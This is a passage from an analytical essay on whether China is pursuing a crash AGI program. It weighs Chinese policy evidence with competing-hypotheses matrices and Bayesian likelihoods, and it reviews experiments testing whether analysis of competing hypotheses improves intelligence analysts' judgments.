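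Plans can also reflect successful lobbying. ChinaTalk argues that the Five-Year Plan shows Chinese AGI researchers gaining influence, because it repeats ideas they had already promoted, such as swarm intelligence and combining general models with specialised ones. Swarm intelligence is the weaker example because it was already in the 2017 plan. The engineer Zheng Nanning, who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Xi's published remarks at that session don't mention AGI, but he or others there may still have discussed it.

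### Founders and the state

The sceptics need founders' aims to be separable from the state's, because otherwise every Chinese founder who wants AGI would be evidence against them.

The best evidence for separating the companies from the government is that the companies have surprised it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that neither Beijing nor Washington knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Some leading figures also disagree openly with the founders about AGI. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei says that China should use AI on practical problems of development, and he leaves the pursuit of AGI to the Americans.

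China's AI companies are independent only as long as the state lets them be. Graylin says that Beijing can still direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed some leading laboratories to optimise their models for Chinese chips before release. This shows that when officials did intervene, they wanted help for the domestic chip industry. The extra work may well have delayed the models.

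Meetings with leaders don't show much either way. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, was invited to meet Premier Li Qiang early in 2026, weeks after his company listed in Hong Kong. Li might have wanted to meet him because of AGI or because of the listing. The assumption that such meetings show little would fail if officials began giving laboratories research goals and deadlines.

### The winner-take-all prize

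Many people in Washington share Kuiken's fear that whichever country reaches AGI second would never catch up. If China's leaders believed this too, they would have a strong reason to put AGI ahead of growth or chip self-reliance.

There is little public evidence that China's leaders believe the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Speakers at an AGI conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026 mostly argued that China could catch up. Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies built products such as WeChat. Graylin argues that AI has no clear finish line and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months, despite tighter export controls. These are the opinions of technologists and business people, and the Politburo may disagree.

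Sceptics can also make too much of this evidence, because a state may run a crash program even if it doesn't expect to win. Graylin cites America's four-year nuclear monopoly as a sign that technological leads don't last, but the monopoly was that short because Stalin ordered a crash program to end it. China ran its own crash program and in 1964 became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon. Both governments made great sacrifices to build a weapon that others already had, because they were afraid of going without it.

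The believers' premise is unsupported, but their reading doesn't depend on it. Beijing would only have to believe that lacking AGI was intolerable and that waiting to copy it was too risky. Restrictions on Chinese access to American models could encourage that belief, as could a new method that Chinese laboratories couldn't work out themselves.

### Compute and other routes to AGI

The premise that AGI needs concentrated compute is solid if AGI comes from larger language models or from AI that automates AI research. Many Chinese scientists expect other advances to matter at least as much.

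Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has described one alternative as a loop. Developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and recognises the physical world. They then give it hands and feet, and it decides what to do using a world model, which simulates how its surroundings respond to actions. The results of its actions then become a training signal that changes the model.

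Others emphasise different parts of this loop. The state-affiliated Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. Zhang Bo, who began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, expects systems to learn first by talking to people, then by acting in virtual worlds, and finally by acting in the physical world. Eddie Wu argues that a system trained on fixed data can't keep improving itself, because even a vast dataset contains only what people have already expressed. Ant Group, a financial technology company, has released a robot-control model that it calls a step toward AGI.

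Brain-inspired research is another possibility. BIGAI is the best-known institute in this field. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University expects a biological stage of AI to follow the embodied one.

An analyst whose indicators all came from language models would miss much of this. The definition of a crash program would still apply, but the state would be diverting different resources from other uses.

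| Route | Scarce resources | What a list built on language models would miss | What would suggest a crash program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied AI | Robots, human operators, records of physical tasks | Robot training centres and data from factories | Officials take robots off production lines for research, or make rival firms pool their data |
| Brain-inspired AI | Neuroscientists and brain data | Grants for neuroscience or medicine | Officials move scientists and equipment out of medical research |
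| Self-improving software | Chips and engineers | Research labelled "agents" or "AI+" | Officials make companies use their best agents for AI research instead of serving customers |

There are good reasons not to rewrite the whole list around robots. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who considers embodied AI crucial, still expects large models to be the foundation of later advances. Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots. Chinese researchers also have a motive to favour theories of intelligence that require fewer chips, because they can't buy as many as their American rivals. Those theories may still be right, but nobody has yet shown that the physical loop leads to AGI.

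This route would also be slow, because robots can't practise in a factory as fast as software can run tests. ChinaTalk describes the Chinese version of self-improvement as far slower than the American one. A government in a hurry would choose it only if it thought the faster routes were unavailable or wouldn't work.

The invented figures for Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong show how much this uncertainty matters. In that example, Beijing kept the chips out in 60% of cases without a crash program and in 10% of cases with one, so its refusal lowered the probability of a crash program from 5% to 0.9%. Now suppose a crash program had a 20% chance of following a route that needs far fewer chips, and that Beijing would keep the chips out in half of those cases. Beijing would then keep them out in 18% of cases with a crash program instead of 10%, and its refusal would lower the probability only to 1.6%.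 If the chance of such a route were 60%, the probability would fall only to 2.9%. Chip imports would still be evidence about Beijing's priorities, but an analyst would also need to look at other resources.

### Would a racing state close its models?

Chan's third test depends on the assumption that a state sprinting to AGI would make its companies stop releasing open models. This assumption was already doubtful for a country that is behind, and the state didn't choose openness in the first place. According to Graylin, DeepSeek released its models to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its technology. If companies release open models for their own reasons, their release decisions are evidence of the state's priorities only when officials force a change.

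The United States is also weak evidence that a state racing to build AGI would close its models, because its leading companies mostly closed theirs without a government order. The premise is unsupported, and a sceptic can drop it without weakening their case much, because the evidence from chips is stronger.

### Mirror imaging on both sides

Artner and colleagues define mirror imaging as the tendency to assume that foreign leaders would behave as we imagine our own would in similar circumstances. People who believe China has a crash AGI program risk this error whenever they infer the program from how valuable AGI would be. A Chinese official who thinks of AI as something like electricity might see no reason to race.

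Chan warns against projecting American attitudes onto Beijing, but he comes close to doing so in his third test. He assumes that if China were racing to AGI, it would keep its models closed as American companies do.

Sceptics can also go wrong by treating Beijing's preference for adoption as a fixed trait. They then see China as practical and the United States as obsessive, without asking what might change either country's approach. US policy changed quickly in 1961, when Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing six weeks after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April.

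Graylin's description of the two countries has this weakness. He compares them to players in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is hunting the stag, which stands for superintelligence, while China catches hares by putting AI to practical use. But in that game, a hunter who knows the other is going after the stag does best by joining in. So under his own model, China would have a reason to change course if its leaders came to believe superintelligence is possible. Graylin hopes the two countries would then cooperate, but they could also race.

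The US Army's *RT Handbook v6* recommends having a red team of specialists act as the foreign leadership, ask questions in the first person and draft the policy papers its members would write. A team playing the Politburo might ask who will work in the factories as the population shrinks, or whether a supplier that Washington can cut off is worth the risk. Those questions point toward AI adoption and domestic chip production. The team should also ask how long China would have to respond if the Americans are right about self-improvement. According to the handbook, analysts can never fully escape their own experience, so the team should include people who have lived and worked in China.

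### Which premises would flip the conclusion

The table adds one premise to the six, that Beijing's present preferences will last.

| Premise | Who needs it | Status | If it is false | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documents use 通用人工智能 to mean AGI | Believers | Conditional | AGI may not be an official aim | A ministry defines the term by a level of ability |
| Published plans reveal priorities | Both | Solid for adoption, unsupported for research | Neither side can rely on what plans mention or omit | Budgets and staffing depart from the plans |
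| Founders' aims are separable from the state's | Sceptics | Conditional | Evidence of a commercial race may be evidence of a state one | Officials give laboratories research goals and deadlines |
| Beijing believes that the winner takes all | Believers | Unsupported | A sprint is less likely but still possible | Leaders describe an American lead as irreversible |
| AGI needs concentrated compute | Both | Solid for language models, conditional for other routes | Chip imports and data centres are weaker evidence | Officials pool robots or physical data |
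| A racing state would close its models | Sceptics | Unsupported | Open models don't count against a sprint | None until officials force a change |
| Beijing's present preferences will last | Sceptics, when they forecast | Conditional | A crash program could begin later | "Explore" becomes a target with a date |

Two of these assumptions could reverse the sceptics' conclusion. If officials were already setting the laboratories' research goals, what looks like a commercial race could be a state program, although the analyst would still need evidence that the state had sacrificed something for it. If Beijing's preferences changed, the sceptics could be right about 2026 but wrong about 2028. The other assumptions mostly affect how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. No single reversal in the table would establish the crash program that the believers see, because even a clear official goal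 of AGI would not show what the state was willing to give up for it.

The *RT Handbook v6* describes "What If?" analysis, a method for anticipating a reversal. The analyst assumes that the unlikely event has happened, works backward through the events that must have led to it, and lists the signs that would have appeared at each stage. Here, the analyst would assume that Beijing has a crash AGI program by the end of 2028. A plausible trigger is that an American laboratory built AI that clearly sped up its own research, and Chinese teams failed to copy it.

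Before a decision to start a crash program, China's best models would probably have fallen further behind over several releases in a row. Technologists like Yao and Yang would have stopped saying in public that China could catch up. The Politburo might have held a study session about self-improving AI, with less attention to farms and factories. After the decision, a Party commission would have started assigning chips and researchers. In a podcast that ChinaTalk quotes, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested that the later China became convinced about AGI, the more it would have to pay to catch up, and that this could be dangerous.

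ChinaTalk expects that if Beijing decided to race, it would follow its scientists' embodied approach rather than the American laboratories' software approach. That seems doubtful if the trigger was an American success with software. Chinese technologists pride themselves on copying a method once someone has shown that it works, and the software approach would need as many good chips as they could get. Analysts should therefore add robots to their indicator lists but keep watching the chips in Hong Kong.

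## Analysis of competing hypotheses, worked through and tested

"What If?" analysis starts from a single imagined outcome. To compare all five hypotheses against the same evidence, many analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer devised ACH at the CIA to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes and giving it too much weight.

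An analyst using ACH ranks hypotheses by how little evidence contradicts them, not by how much supports them. The idea resembles Karl Popper's account of science, in which one black swan refutes "all swans are white" but no number of white swans can prove it. This method partly suits the argument about China, because state funds and plans with target dates support nearly every account of Chinese policy, and counting support would do little to distinguish those accounts. But evidence about a government's aims seldom refutes anything outright, because governments are inconsistent and sources are often wrong.

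### The eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out the procedure as British trainers taught it:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true together.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and things that should have appeared but haven't.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then mark each item as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable under each hypothesis.
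4. Delete the rows that don't help to choose between hypotheses, and reconsider the hypotheses themselves.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks. The hypothesis with the fewest is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the result depends on a few critical items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or undermine it.

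An inconsistent item counts one point against a hypothesis and a highly inconsistent one counts two. Consistent items count for nothing.

### A matrix for China

The five hypotheses can be true of different parts of one country, so an analyst has to ask a question that allows only one answer. A reasonable question is which hypothesis best explains how China uses its scarcest chips and engineers.

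In the matrix below, C means consistent, N neutral, I inconsistent and II highly inconsistent. The marks are illustrative judgments, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them.

| Evidence | Crash program for AGI | Industrial policy | Commercial race | Crash program for chips | Hedging | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing publishes AI plans with dated targets | C | C | N | C | C | Chinese planners set dates for almost everything |
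| The state funds AI and subsidises computing | C | C | N | C | C | Any strategic industry gets this help |
| Founders of leading AI companies say they want AGI | C | N | C | N | N | Racing firms would say so, and no hypothesis rules it out |
| The Five-Year Plan wants to "explore" paths to AGI, with no date | I | N | N | N | C | A sprint needs a deadline, but hedging needs only research |
| Companies still decide how to use their data centres | II | C | C | C | C | A crash program would direct the largest clusters |
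| Planners are trying to curb wasteful data-centre spending | I | C | N | N | N | A government in a hurry would tolerate waste |
| About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips are waiting in Hong Kong | II | C | I | C | I | Companies want them, and they would help a sprint now or later |
| Officials let laboratories buy some Nvidia chips for training | N | C | I | I | C | Officials set the ration, and the exception costs Chinese chipmakers orders |
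| The state runs its lithography project like an emergency | N | II | N | C | N | Ordinary support wouldn't override nationality law |
| Draft rules require licences to export the strongest models | C | C | I | N | C | Officials, not companies, would control releases |

The dated plans, the state funding and the founders' statements contradict none of the hypotheses, so the analyst deletes those rows. Deleting them doesn't change any score, but it removes three items that someone who believes there is a crash AGI program might mistake for support.

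The first column of the next table shows the scores from the remaining seven rows. The other columns show the scores if the analyst drops the lithography report, or treats the two rows about Nvidia chips as one.

| Hypothesis | Seven rows | Without the lithography report | With the Nvidia rows merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program for chips | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hedging | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Industrial policy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
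| Commercial race | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash program for AGI | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The lithography report is the obvious item to doubt, because nobody has confirmed Reuters' account. Without it, ordinary industrial policy moves from third place to first, so the matrix's case for a crash program in chips, rather than ordinary support for the chip industry, depends on one news story.

An analyst can also discount a doubtful item rather than delete it. Under the scoring rule Dhami and colleagues describe, a highly inconsistent item of low credibility counts 1.4 points instead of 2. Industrial policy would then score 1.4 and stay in third place, so the analyst has to decide how much to distrust Reuters and can't leave that to the method.

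The crash AGI program hypothesis ranks last no matter which single row the analyst drops. This is the most robust result in the matrix, but it applies only to a program that would show up in public evidence. A covert military project could leave the evidence in most of these rows unchanged.

### What the score leaves out

The ranking ignores base rates. Crash programs are rare and industrial policy is common, but the matrix gives both the same starting weight. An analyst who believed that ordinary support is five times as common as a crash program for chips would have nowhere to enter that belief.

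It also discards supporting evidence. The founders' statements are among the best reasons to believe in a commercial race, but they add nothing to that hypothesis's score. The same rule favors the hedging hypothesis, which predicts so little that few events can contradict it. A vague hypothesis can therefore score better than a precise one that has made several correct predictions.

An analyst can count related evidence twice. Beijing refused to admit most of the H200s but let laboratories buy some of them. Although both decisions are part of one import policy, the commercial-race hypothesis loses a point for each. When the analyst merges the two rows and judges that keeping most of the chips out fits a chip program despite the exception, the chip-program hypothesis alone has the best score.

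ACH includes no instructions for handling such overlaps. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were fully independent. Making the overlap more obvious worsened the error, apparently because people saw the same pattern twice and copied their marks from one row to the next.

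The requirement that hypotheses exclude one another is also awkward. Suppose that Chinese companies are racing one another to AGI while the state runs a crash program for chips. The stranded H200s would count against the commercial race, since officials overruled the buyers, even though they are what one would expect under the combination. An analyst could add a column for the combination, and if only the draft export licences counted against it, it would score 1 and tie with the leaders in the full matrix. But five hypotheses can be combined in many ways, and CNAS's "messy" mixture of lenses suggests that one of the combinations may be true.

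Finally, Heuer's method doesn't define consistency precisely. One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. Analysts also rely on their own judgment to choose between I and II. If a second analyst agreed with the first on every fact but marked the lithography report I instead of II for industrial policy, that hypothesis would score 1 and tie for first.

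### Two rows with likelihood ratios

The table below redoes the rows on the founders' statements and the H200s using invented probabilities. The priors come from the example about training clusters, and the probabilities for the H200s agree with the earlier example about Hong Kong.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of founders' statements | Probability of chips kept out | Posterior after both | ACH score on both |
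|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program for AGI | 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.4% | 2 |
| Industrial policy | 50% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 47.9% | 0 |
| Commercial race | 30% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 34.1% | 1 |
| Crash program for chips | 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 12.3% | 0 |
| Hedging | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.3% | 1 |

Both methods rank the crash AGI program last, but they order industrial policy and the commercial race differently. The chips favour industrial policy by a ratio of 2 (0.70 / 0.35), and the founders' statements favour a commercial race by about 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40), so together they slightly favour the race. ACH records only the chips, so it puts industrial policy ahead on the evidence.

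The methods also give different results for chips. ACH scores industrial policy and a crash program for chips equally, whereas Bayes' rule makes industrial policy nearly four times as likely. The evidence fits the chip program slightly better. Industrial policy comes out ahead under Bayes' rule only because its prior was five times as high, so the result doesn't hold for anyone who rejects that prior.

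Logarithms show how the two methods are related. They turn Bayes' rule into a sum:

log posterior = log prior + the sum of log P(item | hypothesis) + a constant

An ACH score is a rough version of the middle term with the sign reversed. It would rank the hypotheses correctly if the priors were equal, the items were independent, and every probability fell into one of three classes: high enough to ignore, low, or very low. In the table, 0.40 and 0.95 both fall into the class that ACH ignores. The method also doesn't specify how much a point changes the odds, so a reader who sees scores of 6 and 1 can tell which hypothesis did worse but not by how much. That five-point gap means odds of 32 to 1 if each point halves the odds, and 100,000 to 1 if each point cuts them to a tenth.

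Some organisations have already moved toward likelihoods while still calling the method analysis of competing hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues note that, under a 2013 British Defence Intelligence manual, analysts score each item of evidence from 0 to 4 for how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This lets supporting evidence count, although adding the scores isn't equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

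### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

The experiments give ACH little support, even on the problem it was designed to solve. One of the earliest used the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has settled. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave three explanations to 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. They randomly assigned 12 participants to learn and use ACH and the other 12 to work without it. Later researchers usually cite the journal version, by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008).

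The participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. Early items favoured the ramming and sabotage explanations, but by the end the experimenters thought friction had the best support. After each round, people divided 100 points among the explanations. The ACH group's average for friction rose from 23 points to 32, while the other group's fell from 30 to just under 29. This difference favoured ACH but was small enough to be chance, and neither group finished with friction in first place.

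Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who favoured an explanation after one round rated evidence for it more strongly in the next. They did, and the correlations of 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it were not reliably different. People rarely misread contrary evidence as support, but they gave it less weight.

The results changed when the experimenters separated people by experience. Among those who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it, a large improvement. Among former and current analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. ACH was designed for analysts, but it seemed to help only people who had never been analysts. Even that improvement comes from comparing seven people with five, so it isn't strong evidence that ACH helps them.

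In 2016, Martha Whitesmith ran a test that was closer to real intelligence work, using a disguised version of the case that Iraq had biological and nuclear weapons. She tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff. It did not reliably reduce either confirmation bias or the effect of evidence order on conclusions. The possibility that a source was lying affected people's judgments of credibility most. Real analysts had made the same suspicion central to their case against Iraq, and analysts can't use a matrix to determine how much suspicion is reasonable.

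The bias may also be less common among analysts than ACH's popularity implies. When 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets compared pairs of hypotheses, about 66% weighed the evidence both for and against each one, and 19% relied only on supporting evidence. The other 15%, nine people, relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. They were the least responsive of the three groups to the credibility of the evidence. Only a third of them changed their answer when it changed, compared with 98% of those who weighed both kinds of evidence. This is a bad sign for ACH, although the group was small.

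The usual layout of the matrix may also be a mistake. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence as plain text, as an ordinary ACH matrix, or as a matrix with the hypotheses down the side. Most of those who saw the text or the ordinary matrix chose the hypothesis with more evidence both for and against it, while most of those who saw the hypotheses down the side chose the other one. Reading across a row probably makes it easier to take in all the evidence about one hypothesis. Listing the hypotheses down the side of the China matrix would be easy, but one experiment, mostly on students, is a weak basis for changing a training course.

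### Does it make analysts more accurate?

Dhami and colleagues ran the most informative test of accuracy, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. On average, the analysts were 28 years old and had 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day of ACH training before the task, and the rest took it afterward.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as speaking a certain language or having a job. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives one correct answer:

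| Tribe | Share of population | Probability, given the man's characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

An analyst who handled the 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored base rates, treating the four tribes as equal in size, would have picked Acanda as the most likely tribe, at 36% against 33% for Conda. Given the tribes' actual sizes, Acanda was the least likely of the four.

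Only three of the 25 analysts in the ACH group used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 in the control group. This is probably the clearest harm from ACH in the experiment, because the method includes no instruction to consider base rates and the untrained analysts often thought of them unprompted.

The two groups' final answers were about equally poor. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts correctly chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. Only one ACH analyst put all four tribes in the right order, compared with two of the 16 control analysts who could be assessed. Twenty ACH analysts had ties in their rankings, like those in the China matrix, compared with three of the same 16 control analysts.

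The training did improve some habits. Fifteen ACH analysts checked whether their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, while only one control analyst did. Twenty ACH analysts took some account of how well each clue separated the tribes, compared with eight in the control group. The ACH group also rated the usefulness of clues much more accurately. The average correlation between their ratings and the clues' real value was 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the control group.

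The ACH group failed to turn good judgments of the clues into better answers. Its members who judged the clues well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who judged them badly, whereas in the control group the good judges were more accurate than the bad ones. One likely reason is that ACH has analysts assess each clue carefully and then combine the results with a crude count.

Each analyst also gave a probability for every tribe. Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH group's probabilities as less coherent and marginally less accurate. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Neither difference between the groups was large enough to rule out chance.

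Supporters of ACH can fairly say that most of the trained analysts didn't follow the method properly. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence when choosing a tribe, and 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The experiment therefore tested ACH as recently trained analysts use it, not as Heuer designed it. An agency deciding whether to pay for the training should care more about how trained analysts use ACH, but the result doesn't prove that a careful user would gain nothing.

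Another fair objection is that the task was artificial. The analysts received exact figures and a complete list of hypotheses, so the task couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of possibilities they have missed. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which doesn't help with tidy evidence is unlikely to help with messy evidence. This is persuasive about combining evidence but less so about finding hypotheses. An analyst who had considered only a crash AGI program and industrial policy might well benefit from being told to fill in five columns, one for each hypothesis.

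Karvetski and Mandel tried more realistic evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether graffiti was the work of gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" and the letter-and-number codes that intelligence agencies use for the reliability of sources. Participants first gave the probability they attached to these terms, so the experimenters could calculate the answer that followed from each participant's own estimates.

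ACH did not improve results on any of several tests of consistency. People in both groups gave different answers to cases with the same structure, and changed their minds less than their own numbers implied. Those using ACH also gave weight to evidence that didn't favour either explanation. The cases had no true answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy, and the participants weren't analysts. But the experiment weakens the objection that ACH failed earlier only because the evidence was too neat.

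There is still little research on ACH. The existing studies don't show that it makes analysts much worse, but no good experiment shows that it makes them more accurate.

### The case for keeping the matrix

The best remaining argument for ACH is that it lets other people see and challenge an analyst's reasoning. Heuer thought the matrix could help a group understand its disagreements and make them less personal. For example, Johnson and Chan could each fill in the China matrix, find that they disagreed mainly about the Five-Year Plan, and focus their discussion on that row.

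A matrix is a useful record only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently across the evidence. All 16 control analysts whose work could be checked reached conclusions that followed from their notes. A reader checking the ACH analysts' work would often have been challenging marks that the analysts hadn't based their conclusions on.

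There is also little evidence that ACH helps groups. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version. All of the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger where members had started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it, but it suggests that choosing members who disagree matters at least as much as giving them an ACH matrix.

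A table of likelihoods would make the reasoning just as visible and would also show how strongly each item counted. ACH is easier to fill in, which helps when analysts are busy or uncomfortable with numbers. It makes sense to use the matrix to find neglected hypotheses and locate disagreements, but to leave out the final count. For example, the marks for the lithography report show that this story is what separates two hypotheses, which is useful to know whether or not the total is 2.

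### Correcting and averaging judgments

Agencies can also improve probabilities after analysts have given them. The simplest correction is to rescale an analyst's probabilities for competing hypotheses when they don't add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives the crash AGI program 15%, industrial policy 60%, the commercial race 55%, the crash program for chips 30% and hedging 20%. The total is 180%, so each figure is divided by 1.8. The order stays the same, but the probability of a crash AGI program falls to about 8%. A government that acts at 10% would act on the original figure but not on the corrected one.

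A slightly different correction cut the average error of the 50 British analysts from 23 percentage points to 15. It changed each person's four probabilities as little as possible while making them add up to 100%. The ACH group improved more because its probabilities had been further from adding up to 100%. Dividing each probability by the total would have done slightly better, with an error of 13 points, but one problem with one right answer can't show which correction is better in general.

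Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% lower than the original figure. Averaging only two or three people achieved most of the gain, so an agency wouldn't need a large panel.

These improvements are less impressive than they sound, because some of them came from moving everyone's estimates toward the middle. Guessing 25% for each tribe, with no knowledge of the case, would have given an error of about 13 points, smaller than the typical analyst's even after the correction. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging did make it easier to see that the analysts knew something. The average of all 50 analysts was more accurate than guessing 25% for each tribe, and larger groups of analysts came closer to ranking the tribes correctly, which larger sets of random numbers did not.

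Using ACH first may reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgments. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people gave probabilities before and after applying the method. The groups' average judgments were more accurate before they used ACH, and the difference was greater in larger groups. This may be because a shared procedure led people to make similar mistakes, which averaging can't cancel out.

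Agencies can also correct for excessive caution. Researchers who checked more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Events they called probable happened more often than their figures implied, and events they called improbable happened less often. An agency can correct for this by moving such forecasts away from 50%. Doing the same with estimates of a Chinese crash program would be risky, because the correction depends on a long record of similar questions with known answers. If an analyst gives 5% because the subject is new and hard to observe, moving the figure to 2% would make it look better informed without adding any information.

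Training can help too, if it teaches people to work with probabilities. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Training that took less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over no training, as measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. In another study that Karvetski and Mandel cite, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had just rated more probable, but 83% did after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

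A sensible way to assess whether China has a crash program would start with several analysts who haven't yet discussed the question. Each would write down a prior and the likelihood of each important item of evidence, and someone else would check that their probabilities added up before averaging them. The final report should still show the individual figures. A policymaker who saw only the average of the CIA's six estimates of a Soviet attack in 1969 would not have known how deeply the analysts disagreed.

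Averaging also doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. If all the analysts learned of the lithography project from the same Reuters story and the story was wrong, a panel of 50 would be misled just like the one analyst who filled in the matrix.
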